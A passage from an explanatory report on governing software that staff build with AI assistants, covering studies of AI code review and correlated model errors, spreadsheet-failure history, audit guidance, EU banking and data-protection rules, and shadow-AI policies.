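The mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 items for which every session worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come mostly from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer, and less from mixing models. Using a different model also doesn't guarantee a better review, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, had an F1 of 24.0%, below Claude's score for reviewing in the original conversation.

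The two models also tended to miss the same errors. In the run that produced the 56.7% figure, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had found errors independently, they would have been expected to find about 96 together, but they found 85. Their results probably overlap partly because some errors are easy or hard for any reviewer. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the combined rate only to 58.0%.

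An outside reviewer can raise false alarms of its own. About 9% of the outside models' false alarms apparently came from the reviewer's ignorance, most often when it claimed that a feature or tool in the text didn't exist. The salesperson could get the same kind of report if her assistant used a library that the reviewer had never encountered.

Song acknowledges problems with the study's records. The files contain only Claude Code's summaries of Claude's reviews, not the original output. In one run of same-conversation reviews, 92% of the descriptions already appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song excluded that run. The three runs of Claude's reviews in new conversations found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the run that found 56. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between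 30.0% and 42.7%.

The scoring may also have treated the models differently. A program awarded points when a review named the right line or used words from the Korean description of the error, and Song didn't check the program's matches by hand. In the main run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, which could have lowered Claude's score.

Only a third of the items were code, and on those the advantage was reversed. Claude in a new conversation had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request and 29.8% without it. Song suggests that a model may understand the programming patterns it uses itself, which would help it review its own code. With ten programs and no reported margin of error, the result is too uncertain to support either that explanation or the idea that models have a blind spot for their own code.

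The study could not have settled the question even with perfect records, because Claude inserted the errors on instruction. A model may recognize a mistake it can make deliberately but miss one it makes without noticing. Song therefore also reanalyzed older data in which models had made errors naturally. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by a different model raised the share of errors found by only 0.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no gain. The reviewing models in those data date from early 2024.

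### Mistakes that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If every question had four options and the models chose at random among the three wrong ones, they would agree about 33% of the time.

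*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or a design, and that larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow. According to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*, that study covered more than 130 models and also found that models acting as judges tend to favor models that make similar mistakes to their own. A company that picks the two best models available may therefore get less independence between them than it expects.

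Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied code rather than multiple-choice questions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, then measured how much it helped to run several programs and accept the answer that most of them gave. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs.

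The programs often failed on the same problems. Five programs from different models together solved 91% of the problems, compared with 88% for an average single program. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. Five programs from the same model achieved only 24%. Using different models therefore nearly doubled the benefit but still left more than half of it unrealized, which is the clearest evidence on code that two of the proposed causes are separate.

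*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defense program. This time, coding agents using 23 models and three programming languages wrote 48 programs that passed an entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. The paper traced shared failures to particular mistakes.

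Most of the failures came from deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the difference in size is enormous. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

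Correlated errors make a second opinion less valuable, but combining programs still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times in a million, while groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times on average.

Human programmers also shared mistakes in the 1986 experiment, so this weakness isn't unique to AI. These studies measure mistakes in writing code, not in reviewing it. A model that would have made the same error as the writer may still recognize it when reviewing the code, as the models often did in the experiment by Blain and Noiseux. Reviewers probably share fewer mistakes than writers do, but nobody has measured both on the same security flaws.

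Two models would share some failures even if they had nothing else in common. Ron and colleagues found an ambiguity in the original specification that led some programs to the wrong result. The salesperson's request has a larger gap because it omits the access rules. A second model that reads the same request and code has no more information about those rules than the first.

### The argument for ending human code review

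In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made routine human review unnecessary. The essay presents no new experiment. It lists the purposes of review as finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes, and argues that agents can do all of this more cheaply. Monperrus adds that agents can read the full program, run its tests and fix the problems they find.

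Monperrus argues that requiring people to review AI-written code is a dead end. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so reviewers start to approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests. Review already takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organizations. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

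Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewer from the same model family may miss the patterns that the model that wrote the code tends to produce. To address this, he proposes that advanced models specializing in security approve the code. For missed defects in general, he proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly based on different models, to all agree. He also wants reviewers to report how certain they are and to be able to answer "I don't know".

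The experiments support part of this answer. Stronger reviewers did better in the tests by Xiang and colleagues and by Song. Using several models reduced failures in both studies of repeated programming, one of which Monperrus co-wrote. But the best-known mixed pair in Song's study still missed 43% of the inserted errors. His answer depends on how well a specialized security model finds flaws introduced by models from its own family, and none of these experiments tested that.

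Requiring every reviewer to agree also holds up more sound changes. If each of two reviewers wrongly rejected 12% of sound changes, independently of the other, together they would hold up about 23%, and a person would have to sort those out. The plan to call a person when the agent is uncertain may fail in cases like the division example, where the model expressed no doubt about its wrong verdict. Semgrep's repeated audits of the same code gave different findings, although Monperrus describes agent reviews as deterministic.

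These experiments don't show that people would do better, since none included human reviewers. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft that found that human review was poor at catching deep logic errors. Settling the dispute for an ordinary software team would require having people and agents review the same changes, some with known flaws and some sound, and counting the flaws each group misses and the sound changes it rejects.

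The salesperson's company has a different choice, because no person reviews her dashboard now and an AI review would not replace one. The assistant that wrote the dashboard, reviewing it in a new conversation, would very likely find problems that would otherwise be missed, and a strong model from another AI company might find somewhat more. Neither could confirm that the right colleagues see the right discounts. Monperrus himself leaves to people any change that depends on "requirements that no agent has been given access to", which would include the dashboard's access rules.

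## Audit rules for software built outside IT, and what organizations do about it

Auditors faced this problem long before coding assistants existed, when business staff built budgets, payrolls and trading models in spreadsheets. Professional bodies and regulators eventually wrote rules for software made outside IT. Those rules rarely depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the program, so they can apply to the salesperson's dashboard as well as to a spreadsheet, if they cover her employer.

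### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Thorne and Collins (2026) report in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* that research since the early 1990s has repeatedly found errors in about 1–5% of formula cells. Even at 1%, a spreadsheet with 200 formulas would have an 87% chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent. In practice, errors cluster because people copy a formula down a column, along with any mistake in it. Builders also tend to be overconfident about their accuracy, and inspection misses many mistakes.

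Thorne and Collins classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Wrong formulas, mistyped values and data damaged during moving or sorting account for 71 of them. In 2026, one shifted row in a payment file led California to send Sutter County about $105 million for education instead of the $25 million it was due. The county noticed and returned the difference. Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost about $92 million after someone entered a wrong date.

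Neither case involved an intruder or a publicly accessible page, so an internet scan would have found nothing. The same is true of the dashboard that counted a hotel group's contract six times.

The collection can't show how common such failures are, because it includes only those that became public. *The Importance and Criticality of Spreadsheets in the City of London* (2007) gives some idea of how many stay private. In 23 interviews about how London's financial firms used spreadsheets, the interviewer did not ask about errors, but two people mentioned a recent one that had led to trouble involving "many tens of millions of pounds".

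AI may change the kind of mistake more than the number. Thorne and Collins suggest that it could reduce typing errors but repeat a wrong formula everywhere someone reuses it. This is their argument, not a finding from their cases. If they are right, each error would do more harm before someone notices it but be easier to fix afterward, since one correction may work for all the copies.

### JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

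JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. In its report, the bank partly blamed a spreadsheet error, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). The spreadsheet calculated value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in twenty.

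To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. A rise from 4 to 6 would come out as 20% (2 ÷ 10) instead of 40% (2 ÷ 5). Because the sum is twice the average, every change looked half its real size, which made the position look safer than it was.

A reviewer who didn't know which divisor the modeler intended would have seen a valid formula with a plausible result. An LLM auditor would have the same difficulty without the model's specification.

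The bank's inquiry also found that staff loaded data by hand without enough quality control and often changed the formulas. A risk committee had nevertheless approved the model, under pressure according to Thorne and Collins. By the usual definitions, the model was end-user computing but not an unsanctioned tool. The approval process failed to catch an error, so the case can't show what happens when nobody asks for approval. The error didn't create the trading position, and nobody can say how much smaller the loss would have been with the right formula.

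JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, lists better model governance among the remedies. A committee of the bank's board also recommended reporting more systematically on model approval and model risk, and adding people with risk expertise to the internal audit department. Such expertise matters for AI-built tools too, because an auditor who can read code but doesn't understand the business calculation may approve a formula with the wrong divisor.

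### Guidance for internal auditors

Internal auditors examine an organization's own controls on behalf of its board. In 2010 their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, published guidance on staff-built software, *Global Technology Audit Guide (GTAG) 14*. Its term for the products of end-user computing is "user-developed applications", which would include the dashboard, although the guide predates vibe coding by fifteen years.

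Under the guide, auditors determine what risks such applications pose, then include an audit of them in the annual plan "as appropriate". Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Sprawl* (2010) gives a stricter summary: auditors should examine the applications every year and treat any problem as a control weakness. The institute's wording leaves room for judgement, so an auditor who skips a low-risk application one year has not necessarily departed from the guide.

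IIA Netherlands' *Two new Global Technology Audit Guides* adds that the guide covers how to rate applications by risk and decide which to audit, and includes a sample audit program. An auditor following it would need to see a list of the applications, the risk rating of each and the controls on the important ones. The salesperson's company could not show any of these for her dashboard.

The guide is strongly recommended but not mandatory, and it is written for auditors, so it doesn't oblige the salesperson to declare anything. Any legal obligation has to come from elsewhere, such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. That duty probably doesn't cover a dashboard used only for planning sales visits, but it would cover one that supplied revenue figures for the published accounts.

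The guidance also warned that auditors may be unable to examine some applications because staff keep them on hard drives or flash drives that the regular network backup misses. A dashboard in a personal account on an outside platform is even harder to examine, because the company may have no right to open the account. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *GTAG* on business applications, now in its second edition, lists systems for billing, customer records and sales tills as common examples, so GTAG 14 is the closer match for tools that staff make themselves.

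### European banking rules

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that sets common standards for bank supervision, went further in its 2019 guidelines on technology risk. The guidelines required institutions to apply their software development controls, in proportion to the risk, to systems that business users built or managed outside IT, and to keep a register of those that supported critical functions. The EBA's *Guidelines amending Guidelines EBA/GL/2019/04 on ICT and security risk management* (2025) describe the original rules as covering banks, investment firms and payment service providers.

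An auditor at one of these firms could therefore ask for the register, and then for evidence that someone had specified, tested and approved the tools on it. If a critical function depended on a tool missing from the register, the omission would be a finding.

Much of that text has since been repealed. Since 17 January 2025, EU financial firms have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets common rules for managing technology risk. Finextra's *EBA amends guidelines on ICT and security risk management* explains that the EBA narrowed its own guidelines for this reason. The remaining part covers relations with people who use payment services, according to CMS's *EBA* (2025). CMS and RegAlert's *Final report on amending Guidelines on ICT risk and security management* (2025) disagree about whether that part applies to firms that DORA covers or to those it doesn't,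 but the rules on software development remain repealed under either reading.

DORA's technical standards, reproduced by Springlex (2024), now contain the detailed requirements. Their stated aims include guarding against intrusions and data misuse and preserving data integrity and confidentiality, all of which a staff-built tool can undermine. The standards appear to keep the principle that development procedures also apply, in proportion to risk, to systems built outside the IT function. Auditors should work from the wording of the standards rather than a checklist based on the 2019 guidelines, especially for the register, because a duty in a repealed text doesn't carry over automatically.

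None of these banking rules apply to a kitchen equipment supplier. If the salesperson worked for a bank in Frankfurt, the dashboard would be a matter for banking supervisors as well as a security problem.

### Data protection law when nobody knew

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to employers in every industry and has no exemption for tools that managers did not know about. Its main duties fall on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. The salesperson built her dashboard for her employer's business, using its customer list, so the employer would normally remain the controller.

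As controller, the company must protect the data with measures that suit the risk. In most cases it must also keep a record of how it uses personal data, and the dashboard will be missing from that record. The GDPR requires a contract with any outside firm that handles the data on the company's behalf, and the salesperson's personal account with the coding assistant is unlikely to provide one that covers her employer.

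The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts only when the organization learns of it. But a company that finds out after a year may have to explain why its security measures had not revealed the tool sooner. The law requires appropriate measures, which need not be perfect. A company would be in a much better position if it had told staff where customer data may go and had looked for tools like this one than if it had done neither.

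Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has penalized an organization for data that its staff apparently didn't know they were publishing. Blackpool Teaching Hospitals put spreadsheets online whose summary tables still held a stored copy of the personal data behind them. Thorne and Collins report that the file exposed thousands of staff for ten months and that the hospitals received a £185,000 penalty. The case is only partly comparable to an unknown dashboard, because the hospitals knew they had published a spreadsheet but had missed what it contained.

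Official advice on software that staff build with AI is mostly indirect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2026 about company information in consumer AI services, and its 2023 guidance on shadow IT mainly concerns other companies' products. After the Singapore email breach, the food company Bee Cheng Hiang made a more specific commitment, though it applies only to that company. It promised an independent technical review of AI-generated code involving personal data.

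### Bans

About one in four organizations first responded to generative AI by banning it, according to DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22*. DNV, which sells cyber security services, argues that bans without an approved alternative push employees to unsanctioned tools and leave the organization less safe.

Surveys show that restrictions don't stop everyone. TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease* reports a survey in which 44% of users said that they or their co-workers put confidential or private data into unauthorized AI tools, despite employers' efforts to monitor and block those tools. Asking about co-workers raises the figure, since one careless person can lead a whole team to answer yes. The survey also doesn't measure how many people wanted to use a banned tool but obeyed the rule.

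If the salesperson had obeyed a narrow ban on uploading customer data to outside AI services, her employer would have avoided the one step it cannot undo. A general ban on AI would also have prevented the upload if she had obeyed it, but she would have had more reason to break it because it also forbids harmless uses.

### The claim that approved tools cut unapproved use by 89%

Many security writers recommend supplying approved AI tools instead, and some cite an 89% drop in unauthorized use. Knaisoma, a personal website, presents the figure as a general finding and credits it to Microsoft research published at the RSAC 2026 security conference. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, however, gives it as the result at a single healthcare system that replaced an AI ban with approved tools.

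Both accounts could be true if Microsoft's research described that healthcare system, but then the general version is based on one employer's experience. A healthcare system that starts from a ban is also an unusually favourable case, because all AI use there initially counts as unauthorized.

Some of the fall in unauthorized use would come from relabelling. If 1,000 employees use a banned chatbot and their employer then buys a licence for an equivalent, everyone who switches is no longer counted as an unauthorized user, even though they are doing the same work. That is an improvement if the licensed version protects the data better, but it doesn't mean that people have become more careful about what they type.

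The TechTarget research offers a way to test whether approved tools cut the share of staff who use unapproved AI by 89% everywhere. It found that 79% of organizations officially provide AI services, while 53% of knowledge workers admit to using unsanctioned ones. With an 89% cut, at most 11% of employees with approved tools would use unapproved ones. If 79% of employees had approved tools, the overall rate would be at most 30% (21% plus 11% of 79%), even if everyone else used unapproved ones. That is far below the 53% in the survey.

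The 79% is a share of organizations, not employees, so the comparison is inexact. But to reach 53%, about 47% of employees would have to work where nothing is approved, and all of them would have to use unapproved AI. The 89% is easier to believe if it measures how much people use unapproved tools rather than how many people use them. Staff might then use an approved assistant most of the time and an unapproved one occasionally.

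Other surveys also suggest that approving AI tools replaces only part of the unapproved use. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers use AI in their jobs but only 22% rely exclusively on their employer's tools. BlackFog (2026), a security company, found that 34% of 2,000 respondents used free versions of company-approved AI tools, which may store data on quite different terms from the company's accounts. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports from a panel on health organizations that staff sometimes chose unsanctioned tools even when internal ones were available.

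The reasons staff give would explain this. EMARKETER reports that among health workers who had used unapproved AI, 50% wanted a faster workflow, while about a third said approved tools were missing or lacked the functions they needed. A new licence helps with missing tools, but it helps with speed only if the approved product is as quick to use as the one it replaces.

These figures all measure the use of AI products, not whether staff build fewer unapproved dashboards when they have an approved coding assistant. The number of unapproved dashboards could even rise, because the assistant makes them easier to build.

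### Approved places to build

Some employers go further and provide a platform where staff may build and host their own tools. Auditors can find these tools more easily because an administrator can usually list them. The administrator may also be able to block public sharing for everyone, as on ChatGPT's Enterprise plans.

The evidence for such platforms is mixed. The security chiefs in Nokod's survey thought they could see only 44% of what business users had built, and they probably had mainly company-bought platforms in mind. Staff at SpaceXSI and X made their 24 exposed apps with the group's own product. A company that owns the platform may still not check the list of apps, or may leave the sharing settings unchanged.

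Running a tool on an approved platform also doesn't show whether its code checks each user's permissions or whether its totals are right. The salesperson could rebuild her dashboard on an approved service and reproduce the same $1.2 million error.

### Amnesties and registers

In an amnesty, an employer invites staff to declare the tools they have built and promises not to punish them for building them. The declared tools go into a register, which can also record who owns each tool and what data it uses. The amnesty is meant to reveal that a tool exists, which no code audit can do.

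Support for registers comes mainly from experience with spreadsheets. *The Importance and Criticality of Spreadsheets in the City of London* urged firms to identify their key spreadsheets before testing, correcting and controlling them. Thorne and Collins also call identifying the critical ones the most consequential first step an organization can take, and say many organizations still don't seem to take it. They quote a description of end-user computing as the "dark matter" of corporate IT, plentiful and important but mostly invisible to the people who govern technology.

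This is a good argument for having a register, but it doesn't show that an amnesty would fill one. An organization with a list of 40 declared tools can't tell from the list whether it is nearly complete or missing hundreds. People are also least likely to declare the tools that would embarrass them most, such as one that keeps a copy of the customer list in a personal account. The promise of amnesty has to be believable, and an employer that handles customer data may be unable to keep every declaration confidential, because a declared tool may involve a breach that the employer is legally required to report.

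Registers also go out of date. An AI assistant can add a data source to a tool in minutes, so a tool accurately registered in March as a harmless chart may now include customers' phone numbers.

### Safer sharing

Making new tools private by default reduces accidental exposure, but it can't stop people from choosing the public setting, as the open ChatGPT sites showed. Similarly, an official warning didn't stop public authorities from exposing data in spreadsheets. In November 2023 the ICO warned them to stop releasing original spreadsheets in response to freedom-of-information requests, because they can contain hidden data. Later, South Gloucestershire Council published a file with hidden worksheets that exposed the personal details of 625 people who had commented on a planning application. The London borough of Barking and Dagenham released roughly 6,500 lines of data on people in homeless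 accommodation.

Thorne and Collins conclude that guidance alone is not enough and that organizations need a release process that stops staff from sending out raw workbooks. The leaks show that the advice did not reach or persuade everyone, but it may still have prevented other leaks, since the collection would not include a council that followed the advice and exposed nothing.

The proposed remedy is to export only the visible data to a plain file or a PDF. The equivalent for a dashboard is to send each visitor's browser only the records that visitor may see. Hiding the rest behind a login form or a collapsed column leaves it in the page, just as a hidden row stays in a workbook. Both measures limit what outsiders can reach, but neither would have helped Sutter County with its shifted row.

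### Automatic checks before release

*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) proposes a check that runs before AI-written software goes online and doesn't rely on the builder to remember anything. The idea followed an accident at Anthropic on 31 March 2026, when a faulty packaging rule caused the company to publish about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. The program worked correctly, so functional tests would not have revealed the problem.

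VibeGuard checks a package before publication for source code left in debugging files, passwords and keys in the code, stray private files, packaging rules that fail to exclude such files, and carelessly specified outside components. It blocks publication if the findings are serious enough under a set policy. It also explains how to fix each problem, since the builder may never have heard of the file involved.

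Xie tested the tool on eight invented projects, seven with planted flaws and one without. The tool detected every planted category of flaw, with 17 correct detections and two false alarms (100% recall, 89% precision). It blocked all seven flawed projects and passed the clean one.

These results are encouraging but provide little evidence of how VibeGuard would perform on real tools. Xie calls the recall an upper bound because real projects will contain subtler flaws than the planted ones. VibeGuard also made the right blocking decision on all eight projects, but a gate that blocked everything would have been right on seven, so only one project tested whether VibeGuard lets safe software through.

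The check would probably catch a recognizable access key in the dashboard's code. It doesn't test permissions, so it would not detect that one salesperson can open another region's customer records. It also doesn't test whether sums are correct.

VibeGuard would also have to run where the salesperson publishes. It covers software packaged for two programming ecosystems, but she publishes by clicking a button on a website. Xie's most relevant suggestion for her is that coding assistants run the scan before offering to publish. Xie argues that in vibe coding, "security enforcement that depends on human review is not enforcement at all". That is fair when the builder can't read code, but some of the most useful human checks don't involve code. A colleague who knows that the hotel group's contract is worth $200,000 can see that a figure of $1.2 million is wrong.

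### Review in proportion to the possible harm

No company can examine every small tool thoroughly. By the earlier figures, checking an AI auditor's reports on 500 tools would take about 500 hours, while checking only those on the 50 riskiest would take about 50. The institute's guide and the European rules both allow for this by linking the amount of control to the risk.

Many companies would choose those 50 by the sensitivity of their data, which makes sense for preventing leaks but works less well for catching wrong answers. The spreadsheet behind the 2026 Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, contained starting positions, which are not confidential. The race was run about 37 metres short because the experienced staff who knew the positions needed correcting had left. In Gallatin County, Montana, an error in a spreadsheet used to set taxes caused people to overpay by $8.5 million.

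Thorne and Collins therefore recommend scrutinizing a spreadsheet according to the importance of the decision it supports, not its size or complexity. A company would need to ask both what a tool holds and what people decide with it. The dashboard deserves attention because it holds phone numbers and discounts. If the company uses the sales forecast to decide how many ovens to order, that is a second reason.

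The recommended checks for wrong answers are simple. Someone confirms that all the expected records are present, that units and signs make sense, and that the total agrees with an independent source. The cryptocurrency company Crypto.com took seven months to notice that it had transferred A$10.5 million by mistake, because nobody had made a similar comparison between the payment and the intended refund.

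The evidence for this approach comes from studies of failures, which identify checks that would have caught known errors. These studies don't measure how many errors a company would avoid by adopting those checks, or how often a quick risk rating classifies a dangerous tool as harmless.

### Strict control or easy approval

People who favour easier approval argue that strict control mostly changes what employees admit to. Speed was the main reason Retool's builders gave for avoiding IT, so a longer review would give them another reason to do so. TechRadar points out that a business can't see or audit the workflows that teams build around unapproved tools, and can't replace them if a tool is withdrawn. Many of these tools also meet a real need. As Slater-Robins observes, a custom dashboard that automates an annoying task is a useful business application, but it needs careful management and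 maintenance.

The opposing worry is that approval makes people trust a tool more than the review justifies. Once the dashboard is on an approved list, other regions may use it, load their own customers and plan from its forecast. A flaw that affected twelve people could then affect two hundred. JPMorgan's risk model contained the wrong divisor even though a committee had approved it. An AI audit with 60% recall would leave a vulnerability in most of the tools it examined, so approving tools after a quick scan could give many people false confidence.

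Which risk is greater depends on how many hidden tools an easier process would reveal and how much more people would then rely on them. The surveys of AI use don't measure either for staff-built software. Evidence that employees prefer a convenient approved chatbot doesn't show which risk is greater, because the dashboard lacks the maintenance that a chatbot gets from its maker.

A company can resolve part of the conflict by recording a tool without approving it. It could register the dashboard as known but unreviewed, restrict access to the twelve people who use it, remove the phone numbers and discounts, and withhold approval until someone has checked the permissions and totals. The salesperson would keep her charts, and the "unreviewed" label would prevent others from assuming the dashboard was safe.

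The weakness of this arrangement is that a tool can stay unreviewed permanently, especially if it seems to work. An error in a design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years. By then the building was finished, and its ventilation needed £16 million of remedial work before the hospital was safe to open.
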